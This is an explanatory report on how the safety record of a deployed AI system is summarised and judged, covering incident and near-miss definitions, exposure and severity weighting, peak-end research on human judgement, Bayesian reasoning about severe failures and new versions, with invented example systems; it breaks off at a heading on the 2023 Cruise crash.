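# How the overall safety record of a deployed AI system is judged and reported

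## What is a deployed AI system's safety record, and who reports on it?

The safety record of a deployed AI system is everything known about its failures, near misses and uneventful use over a stated period. A deployed system is one in real use by customers, the public or its developer's own staff, rather than under test. Examples include a chatbot used by millions of people, a fleet of driverless taxis and a coding assistant inside a software company. Most of the record consists of uses in which nothing went wrong. The full record is too long for anyone to read, so developers, regulators and researchers work from summaries, and the choice of summary can determine which of two systems looks safer.

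### What goes into the record

As a working definition, an incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use caused harm or broke a limit set for it. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions that databases, international bodies and laws use, and found that they differ mainly in how they treat harm that could have happened but did not. *Name it to tame it*, from the intergovernmental Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses "AI incident" only for events that caused actual harm and "AI hazard" for events that are only potentially harmful. Reporting laws draw this line in other places.

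In this report, a near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) is the manual for editors of a large public collection of AI incidents. It accepts a near miss, which it calls a "near harm", only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because its safeguard worked as designed. Wei and Heim describe near misses more broadly, as events that could have resulted in harm but did not, which arguably includes the second robot. An evaluator who used this broader description could record many near misses for a system whose safeguards work well.

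Other industries routinely collect data on near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites international aviation rules, which require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and the Basel II framework for banks, which treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, so an AI system's safety record probably contains little information about near misses.

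Counting incidents also requires deciding where one ends and the next begins. If the same fault recurs a hundred times, or appears in a hundred deployments of one model, an evaluator can count one incident or a hundred. This choice has a large effect on the totals, and Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database contain hundreds of instances of the harm under study and others only one.

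Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have happened, measured in miles, sessions, conversations or another unit that suits the system. Mengesha and colleagues define it as the opportunity for harm to occur, which can be much narrower than total use. Their case study looked at whether chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. A chatbot has no real chance to fail in this way when a user asks for a recipe, for example. The study counted as exposure only the conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

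The failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure. A failure here is any time the system did something it should not have done, so an evaluator has to state which failures the rate includes. An evaluator could divide self-harm failures by all conversations, including those about recipes, or by only the conversations in which a user was at risk. Both calculations would be arithmetically correct, but the first would give a far lower rate.

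A plain failure rate counts a wrong opening time the same as a fatal piece of advice. To combine such different failures, an evaluator gives each one a severity weight, a number for how bad it was. If *n* failures have weight *w*, they contribute *w × n* to the severity total, which is the sum of these products over all weights. Dividing the total by exposure gives a severity-weighted rate. Choosing *w* is difficult because one number has to represent several dimensions of harm. The OECD's list of these dimensions includes the harm's type, its scale and whether it can be reversed, and the OECD notes that financial loss is easier to quantify than damage to a reputation.

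Road authorities have long weighted crashes by severity. Maryland's scale, reproduced in the US Federal Highway Administration's *Focusing on Crash Severity in HSIP Project Selection*, gives a fatality 15 points, an incapacitating injury 7, a lesser injury 4, a possible injury 2 and property damage alone 1. *Crash-Based Identification (‘Reactive’ Approaches)*, from the World Road Association (PIARC), quotes a 1973 scale that gives a serious or fatal crash 9 points and a minor-injury crash 3.5. Under the method PIARC describes, each crash takes the weight of its worst injury, so a crash that seriously injures two people scores the same as one that seriously injures one. North Carolina's transport department (NCDOT) applies the same rule and records a crash with one serious injury and six possible ones as a serious-injury crash. Both methods therefore count only the worst injury in each crash,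 even before anyone adds up a year's crashes.

### Four kinds of document

What is known about a system depends first on who noticed the failure. Developers monitor their systems' inputs and outputs automatically, but Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Some harms become known only because the person affected complains or a journalist writes about them. Writers produce four kinds of summary from this uneven material.

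A report on a single incident reconstructs what happened and why. The developer, the company operating the system, a regulator or an outside investigator may write it for readers who have to fix the fault or decide who is responsible. These two uses conflict because, as Wei and Heim point out, a company that expects a fine has less reason to report an incident voluntarily.

A database count is the number of incidents in a public collection, which editors and volunteers compile mostly from news stories for researchers, policymakers and the public. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them in October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). In that database, a "report" is a source document such as a news article, and several can describe the same incident, so a count of reports largely measures press coverage.

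A rate study divides failures by measured exposure, usually so that regulators and the public can compare a system with an alternative. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) discuss a study that compared crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles by the taxi company Waymo with benchmarks for human drivers. Only Waymo knew the mileage in enough detail to make that comparison. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, because the people best placed to calculate a rate often have a stake in the result.

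A safety review or audit gives an overall verdict on a system's risk. The developer or an outsider writes it for the people who decide whether to release, buy, license or restrict the system. The writer can draw on incident reports, counts, rates and test results, and so has the most room for judgement about how much weight to give each.

### Use, tests and training

Many of the best-known AI events of 2026 happened in tests, so it matters whether a given failure belongs in a deployed system's record. Testers work under controlled conditions and often try to make the system fail. A failure in such a test is good evidence that the system can fail in that way, but poor evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use. Ten failures in a thousand hostile prompts is a very different rate from ten failures in a million customer sessions, and no one can sensibly pool the two. Sidhu and colleagues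 stress that deployment can bring out failures that no test anticipated, so a clean test result does not show that a system has been safe in use.

Training is even further from deployment, because the developer is still changing the system and the version that misbehaved may never reach a user. A system does count as deployed when the developer's staff rely on it for their daily work, since both the work and any damage are real. Reviewers should still list internal use separately, because staff may have newer versions or wider permissions than customers, and outsiders have few ways to find out how much internal use there was.

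A test can also cause harm if the system reaches computers or people outside it. Such an event is an incident and is evidence of what the system can do, but it shouldn't be divided by the number of customer sessions. Atherton and McGregor normally leave errors out of the database if they stay inside testing and have no consequences, but a test that leads to a concrete harmful event may qualify. California's law on advanced AI models makes a similar exception for deceptive behaviour in evaluations designed to elicit it.

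Some counts still include tests. When Mengesha and colleagues ran an automated search of the AI Incident Database for their self-harm question, three of the twelve full matches for 2025 were reports of safety tests. California's disengagement reports, a public record of interventions during road testing of driverless cars, can also mislead when used to rank companies. Lin and colleagues note that each company chooses its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy, so its disengagement rate reflects the test programme as well as the car.

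### Three invented systems

In this invented example, how safe each system looks depends on how its record is summarized. Three deployed systems, A, B and C, each serve 10 million sessions in a year. System A has one failure of severity 100, in month 3. System B has five failures of severity 4 every month. System C has ten failures of severity 4 in each of the first eleven months and none in month 12.

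| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in the year | 1 | 60 | 110 |
| Failures per million sessions | 0.1 | 6 | 11 |
| Severity of the worst event | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Severity total in month 12 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Severity total for the year | 100 | 240 | 440 |
| Severity total per million sessions | 10 | 24 | 44 |

A has by far the most severe single event of the three. B has the worst final month, since it is the only one still failing. C has the worst total for the year, with more than four times the severity of A. A reader who remembers A's disaster and C's clean December may well rank C as the safest. Psychologists call judging a past experience by its most intense moment and its end the peak-end rule.

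The final-month figure is fragile because it depends on when the year closes. If the year had closed one month earlier, C would have had the worst final month, at 40 against B's 20.

The total depends on the weights, although it seems more reliable because it uses every failure. A's one failure counts 25 times as much as one of the small failures. At a ratio above 60, A's total would exceed B's, and above 110 it would exceed C's as well. Ratios on both sides of those thresholds are in use. Suppose that A's failure was a death and that every failure of B and C was property damage. On Maryland's weights, the totals would be 15, 60 and 110, and C would remain the worst. In national cost figures for American road crashes, in 2016 dollars, a fatal crash costs about $11.3 million and a damage-only crash $11,900, a ratio of roughly 950 to 1. On those figures, A would be the worst of the three, with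 more than eight times C's total.

Exposure can also change the ranking. The three systems served the same number of sessions, so dividing by sessions did not change their order. If C had served 20 million sessions, its severity total would still be the highest, but its rate would fall to 22 per million sessions, just below B's 24.

Highway engineers face the same choice when they decide which roads to repair first, and they have not agreed on one method. FHWA reports that Virginia ranks intersections by deaths and severe injuries over three years, while Illinois uses all crashes to find its dangerous curves. PIARC warns that ranking by number of crashes favours busy roads, and that ranking by crash rate can put a quiet road at the top after a few chance collisions. Each method gives different priorities, and an engineer has to know what the repairs are for before judging any of the rankings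 wrong.

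## Do people judge a record by its worst moment and its end?

Research on the peak-end rule also found that the length of an experience has little effect on how people judge it afterwards, a tendency called duration neglect. If people who review AI systems show both tendencies, one severe failure and a quiet final month could decide their verdict, and a fault that lasted eleven months would count for little more than one that lasted a month. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on pain, films and music, and it supports a narrower claim than popular accounts of the rule make.

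### Adding, averaging and picking out moments

A person could judge an unpleasant episode by adding up the discomfort of every moment. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993), in *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, call this temporal integration and illustrate it with a course of painful injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by the pain of the eighth and ninth, overall suffering is a sum. On this view, an extra unpleasant moment always makes an episode worse, a principle they call temporal monotonicity.

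A person could also average the moments. An average can break the principle that adding an unpleasant moment makes an episode worse, because adding a mildly unpleasant moment to a very unpleasant episode lowers its average unpleasantness. The peak-end rule is a special kind of average that counts only the worst and last moments.

A 1992 experiment by Varey and Kahneman, which Fredrickson and Kahneman describe, shows how much these methods can differ. Participants read discomfort ratings from 0 to 10 that another person had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant episode, such as listening to a loud drill. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although the first is the second plus five more minutes of discomfort.

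| | 2-5-8 | 2-5-8-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 19 |
| Average of all ratings | 5 | 4.75 |
| Average of peak and end | 8 | 6 |

The longer series is worse only when judged by its total, so the participants, who preferred it, can't have been judging by the total. They could have been using either kind of average. Across all the series in the experiment, peak and end together accounted for 94% of the variation in judgements, and length for only 3% more.

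### Films, cold water and hospital patients

Fredrickson and Kahneman then tested how people judge their own experiences. They showed 32 students at Berkeley plotless films, six pleasant and six unpleasant, whose images changed little from start to finish. One showed a puppy playing with a flower and another showed an amputation. Each film had a short version and one about three times as long, and each student saw some films in the short version and others in the long one. The students moved a slider to report how they felt from second to second, and after each film they marked on a line how much pleasure or discomfort it had given them overall.

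For pleasant films, the overall rating had a correlation of 0.77 with the peak, 0.70 with the end and 0.13 with length (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation). For unpleasant films, the figures were 0.76, 0.66 and 0.25. Students rated the longer unpleasant films as somewhat worse, but their discomfort had also risen as those films went on. Once the researchers allowed for peak and end, the correlation with length fell to about zero for both kinds of film. Students gave length little weight even though they had noticed it, estimating the long versions at about twice the length of the short ones.

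Summaries of the study rarely mention that, for the unpleasant films, the end added almost nothing to the prediction of the overall rating once the peak was known, partly because the two were nearly the same. They also rarely mention that the researchers calculated each student's average feeling during each film but dropped it from the analysis because it offered no new information. The study therefore shows that two moments are enough to predict the overall rating, but not that the average would predict it badly.

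In a second study, 96 students ranked the same films at the end of the session. Half knew beforehand that they would. For the unpleasant films, the correlation between length and ranking was 0.24 among students who knew and 0.12 among those who had to judge from memory. The gap was only marginally significant, but it suggests that people neglect duration more when they haven't prepared to judge.

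In the best-known experiment on the rule, described in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) asked 32 male students to hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the researchers raised the temperature by about one degree. The last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most students. The students then chose which trial to repeat.

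Twenty-two of the 32 participants, or 69%, chose the longer trial. Among the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds, 17 chose it. The figure of about 80% sometimes given in popular accounts applies only to this group. Of the other eleven, five chose the longer trial and six chose the shorter one. In a repeat of the experiment without the moment-by-moment ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the longer trial. Roughly a third of the people in each version therefore chose the trial with less total discomfort, and the milder ending mainly influenced those who felt the improvement.

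In a 1996 study, Redelmeier and Kahneman applied the method to hospital patients, 154 having a colonoscopy and 133 having lithotripsy, which breaks up kidney stones with shock waves. Hsu, Propp and colleagues (2018) report in *Mental effort and discomfort* that patients rated their pain every 60 seconds and were asked within an hour of the procedure how much total pain they had felt. Their peak pain and their pain in the last few minutes predicted their answers well, and their average pain improved the prediction a little. The length of the procedure did not predict their answers, even though the question asked for a total.

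Patients whose procedures end badly may differ from other patients in other ways, so this study could not show that the ending itself changed the memory. The randomized trial in *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) tested this by adding a short, milder interval to the end of the procedure for half of its 682 patients. Those patients remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. But a milder ending can lower an episode's average discomfort as well as its peak-end score, so the trial, like the cold-water study, is better evidence that people don't add up the discomfort of each moment than that they don't average it.

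### How well the average does

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes from research on the peak-end rule. The correlation between peak-end scores and overall judgements was 0.581, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.487 to 0.661. This is a large effect by the standards of psychology, but it means that peak and end account for only about a third of the variation in judgements. Peak and end predicted judgements better than the first moment, the mildest moment or the trend did. Duration had essentially no effect, which strongly supports duration neglect. However, the peak-end effect was about the same size as the effect of the overall average, so the meta-analysis gives no reason to think that people ignore the average.

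Hsu and colleagues found much the same in a single experiment with 401 participants, who did a tiring mental arithmetic task in five to nine blocks. Participants rated their discomfort after each block and later judged their total discomfort. The later judgements correlated at 0.86 with the average rating, 0.84 with the peak, 0.76 with the end and −0.03 with the length of the task. Judgements of mental effort correlated more strongly with the average (0.77) than with the actual total (0.58).

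Averages and peaks do about equally well in such experiments partly because they rise and fall together. A medical procedure with a very painful moment usually has a high average too. An AI system's safety record can have a high peak and a low average, because failures are rare and some are far worse than others. System A in the invented example had the worst single failure of the three systems and the lowest severity total. Whether a reviewer judged by the average or the peak would matter much more for that record than it did for the films, and experiments in which the two measures give similar results can't show which one the reviewer would use.

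Music provides a slightly better test. In *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences*, Schäfer, Zimmermann and Sedlmeier (2014) played 54 students songs whose emotional intensity rose and fell. The students' overall ratings mostly followed the average, but the peaks and the end also had a substantial influence. Schäfer and colleagues concluded that people average the moments but give some of them extra weight. This is probably the most sensible reading of the literature as a whole.

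For longer or more varied experiences, the average seems to predict people's judgments even better. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In a study of whole days with samples from three countries, the average feeling, weighted by how long each part of the day lasted, best predicted how people judged the day. They largely ignored how the day ended, and peaks mattered mainly when they compared one day with another. In a study of holidays lasting 2 to 16 days, the average across 24-hour periods again best predicted remembered happiness.

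In *From Experience to Memory* (2019), Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues had 40 students in a laboratory watch a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes that began cheerfully and turned violent. Afterwards the students rated their feelings in each episode and the film as a whole. The average of the episode ratings predicted the overall rating better than the peak and end did. The sample was small, and the students rated the episodes after the film rather than during it. Even so, a year of an AI system's failures is more like a film with a plot than like holding a hand in cold water, because the failures differ in kind and meaning.

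The effect also weakens with time. Strijbosch and colleagues describe a holiday study in which peaks and ends predicted overall judgements one day and three weeks after the trip, but not after seven weeks. According to Li and colleagues, people then rely less on memories of particular moments and more on their general knowledge of the event. A reviewer who looks back over a year without notes may likewise rely on the system's general reputation, which would be a different source of error.

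### The wording of the question

Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands*, tested the peak-end rule in everyday life, using 131,575 well-being reports from 1,889 people across four samples. Peaks and ends disproportionately influenced how people later judged the whole period. The size of the influence depended on whether the question was global or more specific, and on whether the researchers defined peaks and ends as single moments, days or weeks.

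Safety reviewers also choose between global and specific questions. Readers asked "Is this system safe overall?" must decide what to combine and how, whereas "How many failures did it have per million sessions last year?" specifies the calculation. Fredrickson and Kahneman suspected that answers to broad questions such as "How was the movie?" mainly reflect the most intense or final moments, and they recommended reminding people of specific points in time before asking them to judge. The colonoscopy and arithmetic studies show that using the word "total" is not enough.

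The unit is just as important. In the invented example, every failure had a severity of 4, and only system C had no failures in the final month. If the unit is a single failure, and a month without failures counts as zero, system B's peak-end score is (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 and C's is (4 + 0) / 2 = 2, so C looks safer. If the unit is a month, B scores (20 + 20) / 2 = 20 and C scores (40 + 0) / 2 = 20, so they tie. Neither score reflects C's much higher severity total for the year. Anyone who says a reviewer "followed the peak and the end" should say which unit the reviewer had in mind.

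### Judging someone else

Reviewers of an AI system judge conduct they did not live through, so in this respect the closest experiments are those in which one person judges another's experience or behaviour.

In the research on colonoscopies, the attending physician and nurse each judged the patient's overall discomfort without seeing the patient's own ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments dominated these judgements too, and that the judgements were unrelated to the length of the procedure, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes. The effect appeared even though the staff were professionally trained and were not in pain themselves. However, they watched the procedure in person, which is different from reading a chart a month later.

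In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener and colleagues (2001) asked people to rate invented lives. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above the same life with additional, mildly pleasant years. They also rated a terrible life as more desirable when it had extra years that were only moderately bad. Averaging the quality of all the years would give both results, since the added years pull the average towards the middle. But the effect was weaker when the moderate years came in the middle of the life instead of at the end. Their position wouldn't change an average, so this difference shows that participants gave the ending extra weight.

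Newman, Lockhart and Keil (2010), in *"End-of-life" biases in moral evaluations of others*, studied judgments of moral character, which are closer to a safety verdict. In four experiments, people gave heavy weight to how someone behaved at the end of life, even after a far longer period of opposite behaviour. For example, a person who is unkind for decades but generous in the last months gets much credit for the generosity. The effect appeared only when the change was intentional and came just before death. Newman and colleagues think it occurs because people infer that the person's "true self" has finally emerged.

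That explanation fits AI systems poorly. When a deployed system improves in December, it is usually because its developer changed it, so a reviewer need not assume that the earlier behaviour was out of character. Some readers might still assume this, particularly about chatbots that converse like people, but the experiments did not test it.

A reporting year also differs from a life because the system normally keeps running afterwards. A 1991 experiment by Fredrickson suggests that this matters. Participants talked with a new acquaintance for several hours, some believing that the relationship would end that day and others expecting to meet again. Fredrickson and Kahneman report that judgements of the whole relationship closely followed feelings in the last conversation among those who thought it was over, but that this link was completely absent among those who expected it to continue. A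 reviewer who sees 31 December as an arbitrary date may therefore give no special weight to the last month before an annual report, whereas the last month before a developer withdraws a system could get much more.

People do not expect others to judge an experience by its peak and end. Cojuharenco ran four experiments in which some participants had an experience and rated it, and others tried to guess the rating by asking questions. The guessers mostly thought of the rating as an average of momentary impressions, and they also asked about the other person's character and attitudes. So a reviewer may sincerely believe that a verdict reflects the average and be partly wrong. This is a reason to observe what reviewers do with a record instead of asking them how they weighed it.

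Li and colleagues surveyed 324 outpatients at a Chinese hospital. Patients' trust in their doctor correlated at 0.86 with their rating of the end of the visit, 0.84 with their rating of its main part and 0.83 with their rating of its peak moments. The end had the highest correlation, but the differences are too small to mean much. The patients also gave all the ratings in one questionnaire, so a generally good or bad impression could have raised or lowered every answer.

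Annual employee appraisals are a closer parallel than any of these, since a manager judges another person's conduct over a year from records and impressions. An employee's record, like an AI system's, can have extremes, a trend and an average that support different conclusions. Managers usually also know the employee and share an office with them, whereas few outside reviewers of an AI system know its users or work alongside them.

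### From a felt experience to a file of documents

Varey and Kahneman's experiment is the closest of these studies to a safety review. Its participants felt no discomfort themselves and worked from a written series of numbers rather than from memory, yet peak and end predicted their judgements very well. The peak-end rule therefore does not seem to depend on having lived through the experience. Poor memory is also unlikely to explain why participants neglected the length of an episode, since the series showed it. However, the episodes lasted only 15 to 35 minutes and the participants had nothing at stake, whereas a safety reviewer has more material and more time, and usually has to justify the verdict to someone.

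Documents can also make duration harder to overlook. Fredrickson and Kahneman regard duration neglect as a matter of attention and expected that it might disappear if someone pointed out the duration more explicitly. Li and colleagues cite later research in which people gave duration more weight once it was made more noticeable. A table of monthly failures and sessions shows a reviewer how long the record is, while a reviewer reading a narrative of the year's main incidents may have to work it out.

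A report's layout may also affect how readers judge the record. *On the making of an experience* describes two experiments on whether people see an experience as a single whole or as several parts. When the experience was broken into parts, its pattern over time had substantially less influence on people's overall judgement. Asking people for continuous ratings had a similar effect, possibly because they then divided the experience up themselves. Separate monthly sections might likewise reduce the influence of a good December on how readers judge the year. This is a guess that would need testing, since the experiments concerned experiences rather than documents.

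Duration is harder to apply to AI systems. A longer procedure means more pain for a patient, but a longer record can mean more months of failure, which make the record worse, or more uneventful use, which makes it better. A reviewer who neglects the months of failure will be too lenient on system C. On monthly figures, C gets the same peak-end score as a system that had one month at a severity total of 40 and no failures afterwards, although C did eleven times the harm. A reviewer who neglects uneventful use will be too harsh on a popular system, because ten failures in a hundred million sessions will look as bad as ten in one million.

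Uneventful use is also much more common in safety records than in the experiments. Almost every second of a painful procedure involves some pain, but System B had only 60 failures in 10 million sessions, so a reviewer who pictured its average session would picture one in which nothing went wrong. People who can sense the average discomfort of a ten-minute task probably can't sense such a low failure rate and have to calculate it. This is some reason to expect memorable failures to influence AI reviews more than the studies of days and holidays would suggest.

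A last difference is who decides what the peak is. Li and colleagues point out that in the pain experiments the peak is the highest rating the person gave, whereas in many field studies the researchers choose in advance which moments to ask about. Similarly, the reviewer of an AI system depends on a developer or journalist who has already decided which failure to describe at length. The reviewer may mistake the failure described in most detail for the worst one.

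### An experiment with AI reviewers

None of the experiments above tested people who review AI systems for a living. A direct test would not be difficult to build and could start with the three invented systems. Researchers could recruit auditors, safety staff at AI companies and officials who buy software, and give each of them twelve-month records for systems A, B and C. The records would list the sessions in each month and every failure with its severity weight. The reviewers would then say which system had been least safe over the year.

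A reviewer who names A probably judged by the worst event, one who names B by the final month, and one who names C by the total. But a reviewer might also name A because they gave its one failure a higher severity weight, which would be a disagreement about weights rather than a peak effect. The main test should therefore use pairs of records that differ in only one respect.

| Record | Total | Monthly average | Average of worst and last month |
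|---|---|---|---|
| C, clean month last | 440 | 36.7 | 20 |
| C, clean month first | 440 | 36.7 | 40 |
| B, twelve months | 240 | 20 | 20 |
| B, with a thirteenth month of severity 4 | 244 | 18.8 | 12 |

The two versions of C contain the same failures in a different order. If reviewers rate C as safer when the clean month comes last, the ending has influenced them. The pair for B adds a milder month to a bad record, as in the 2-5-8-4 series. A reviewer who adds up severity should rate the longer record very slightly worse. A reviewer who averages severity by month should rate it slightly better, which may be reasonable because the extra month also brings extra use. Only a reviewer who judges by the worst and last months should see a large improvement, because the score based on those two months falls by 40%, while the monthly average falls by about 6%.

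Each reviewer should see only one version of a record, because people who see both will notice what differs and may give it more weight than they would in a real review. To separate judgements of the past from forecasts, half the reviewers should rate the system's safety over the past year and the other half should predict its failures in the next one. The order of events could reasonably affect the forecasts, since a clean final month may be sound evidence that next year will go better. An effect on the ratings of the past year would be much harder to defend, because both versions of C did the same harm.

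Three further comparisons would connect the results to the earlier research. In the first, some reviewers would answer a global question and others would estimate the severity total, to test the wording effect that Scharbert and colleagues found. In the second, some would get the record as a monthly table and others as a narrative with the same facts. In the third, some would keep the record in front of them and others would give their verdict from memory a week later. If the order of C's months affected only the reviewers who worked from a narrative or from memory, a better document would fix the problem. If it also affected reviewers with the full table in front of them, they would need a fixed method of calculation as well.

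## When does the worst event or the latest version deserve extra weight?

A reviewer may have good reason to judge a system mainly by its worst failure or its newest version. The worst failure may account for most of the harm, or it may be the first sign of a flaw that will cause more. The newest version may be the only one still in use. Whether these reasons hold depends on the numbers in the record and on whether the reviewer is judging past harm or predicting future harm.

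### When one event causes most of the harm

Suppose a system has 1,000 failures that each cause 1 unit of harm and one that causes 10,000 units. The total is 11,000 units, and the severe failure accounts for 91% of it. A reviewer who counted all the small failures but ignored the severe one would miss most of the harm.

However, the reviewer needs no special rule about worst events to reach this result, because adding up the harm already gives the severe failure 91% of the total. If its harm had been 100, its share would be 9%, and a reviewer who still judged the system by that failure would overlook most of the harm. This argument therefore justifies weighting the worst event only in proportion to the harm it caused.

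Real harm can be almost as concentrated. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) examines 184 incidents and accidents at nuclear power plants and attributes 60% of the total damage to the Fukushima disaster. A Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with a few very large values, would produce such a share if its tail exponent were 0.4, which would make an event ten times as costly only about 2.5 times as rare. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) presents evidence that the largest accidents, including Fukushima and Chernobyl, don't fit the distribution that describes the smaller ones. In such a field, a long list of minor events is a poor guide to how bad the worst one could be. AI failures may be distributed quite differently.

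Concentrated harm also makes a single year's total an unreliable forecast. Suppose the invented system's small failures cause 1,000 units of harm every year, and its 10,000-unit failure happens once a decade on average. The long-run average is then 2,000 units a year. The total is 1,000 in a typical year, half the average, and 11,000 in a year with the severe failure, 5.5 times the average. Both totals are accurate for their years, but a reviewer who wants to predict next year's harm also has to estimate how often the severe failure will happen.

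None of this works unless the record shows which failures were severe. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor in a driverless car, which can intervene when there is no danger or fail to intervene when there is. Their example has 50,000 decisions with two errors of each kind. If a needless intervention has a weight of 1 and a missed danger has a weight of 1,000 (both figures are invented), the errors total 2,002. But if the log recorded only "four failures", the total could be as low as 4 or as high as 4,000. Salako and Muhammad found that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

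### When one failure reveals a flaw

A severe failure can matter more for what it reveals than for the harm it did. In another invented example, a reviewer thinks a system has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw. The system would fail severely once per million sessions on average with the flaw, and once per billion without it. It then has one severe failure in its first million sessions.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the new chance of a flaw. If failures occur independently and a reviewer expects *λ* of them, the chance of seeing exactly one is *λe*<sup>−*λ*</sup>.

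| | Flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance before the failure | 1% | 99% |
| Expected failures in a million sessions | 1 | 0.001 |
| Chance of exactly one failure | 36.8% | 0.0999% |
| Chance before × chance of one failure | 0.368% | 0.0989% |
| Chance after the failure | 79% | 21% |

The last row divides each product by the sum of the two, so the chance of a flaw is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.0989), or about 79%. Because of one event, the reviewer's forecast rises about seventyfold, from 0.011 to 0.79 severe failures per million sessions.

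A million sessions without a severe failure would have changed the estimate much less, lowering the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.37%. A severe failure is stronger evidence here because it would be very surprising in a sound system, while a million sessions without one is unremarkable in a sound system and fairly common in a flawed one. A reviewer can therefore react far more strongly to one severe failure than to a long period without any, and not be biased.

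The result depends on the starting assumptions. If the chance of a flaw had been 0.1% beforehand, one failure would raise it to only 27%. The number of sessions matters even more. If the one failure had come in 10 million sessions instead of one million, the chance of this flaw would fall to about 0.05%, because the flaw should have caused about ten failures by then. A real reviewer would also consider a milder flaw that causes one failure in 10 million sessions, which this evidence would make more likely. To tell whether a failure is alarming or mildly reassuring, the reviewer therefore needs to know how much uneventful use surrounded it.

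A reviewer who thinks of a flaw only after reading about a failure can easily choose numbers that make the flaw look probable. Looking for the cause is a better check. If engineers can reproduce the failure and trace it to a flaw that every copy of the system shares, the reviewer no longer has to infer the flaw from a single event.

### When a new version replaces the old one

Old data may describe a system that nobody uses any more. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, describe the way modern AI systems make decisions as "often in flux", because developers retrain them and release new versions. They argue that standard calculations of the average time between failures are therefore insufficient. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software.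 For machine-learning components, data from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain the models well enough to carry the evidence over.

On this view, a forecast should rest entirely on the latest version, but that version usually has the shortest record. Suppose version 1 of a system had 20 failures in 10 million sessions, or 2 per million, and version 2 has had none in 500,000. If the update had fixed nothing, version 2 would average one failure in that many sessions, and the chance of seeing none would still be *e*<sup>−1</sup>, or 37%.

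Combining the versions gives 20 failures in 10.5 million sessions, or 1.9 per million, which is too high if version 2 really is better. If version 2's true rate is 0.2 per million, the combined rate is nearly ten times too high. Even after version 2 has run for 10 million sessions with two failures, the combined rate would be 22 in 20 million, or 1.1 per million, still more than five times too high. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) notes that, in general, the more data an assessor has on the old system, the more slowly the estimate reaches the new system's true rate. Combining the versions can also hide a deterioration. If version 2 had five failures in its first 500,000 sessions, its own rate would be five times the old one, but the combined rate would rise only to 2.4 per million.

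*Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* recommends modelling the change itself, which requires experts to judge what the new design is likely to have altered. In the invented case, engineers might judge it equally likely that the update cut the rate to 0.2 failures per million sessions and that it did nothing. Version 2's 500,000 clean sessions would raise the chance that the update worked from 50% to 71%, and the forecast would be 0.72 failures per million.

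| Method | Forecast for version 2, failures per million sessions |
|---|---|
| Version 1's record only | 2 |
| Both records combined | 1.9 |
| Even chance that the update worked, revised after 500,000 clean sessions | 0.72 |
| Version 2's record only | 0 |

This forecast depends heavily on the engineers' opinion. The forecast would be 1.6 per million if they had put the chance of success at 10%, and 0.28 per million if they had put it at 90%. The method at least makes the reviewer state that opinion, whereas using either version's record alone hides it.

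Software reliability researchers have tried to limit the influence of such opinions. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a conservative method for cases where a replacement system is thought to be better than the original. In such methods, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then adopt the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies a similar approach to driverless cars, assuming that conditions after a change are no worse than before. Its example is a move from autumn and winter driving to spring and summer, which shows that old data can become unrepresentative even if the software stays the same.

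A reviewer who assumed that version 2 is no worse than version 1 could keep using version 1's good record, but could not claim an improvement on that basis. The reviewer would also need a reason for the assumption, such as knowing exactly what the developer changed, because 500,000 clean sessions are too few to establish it.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

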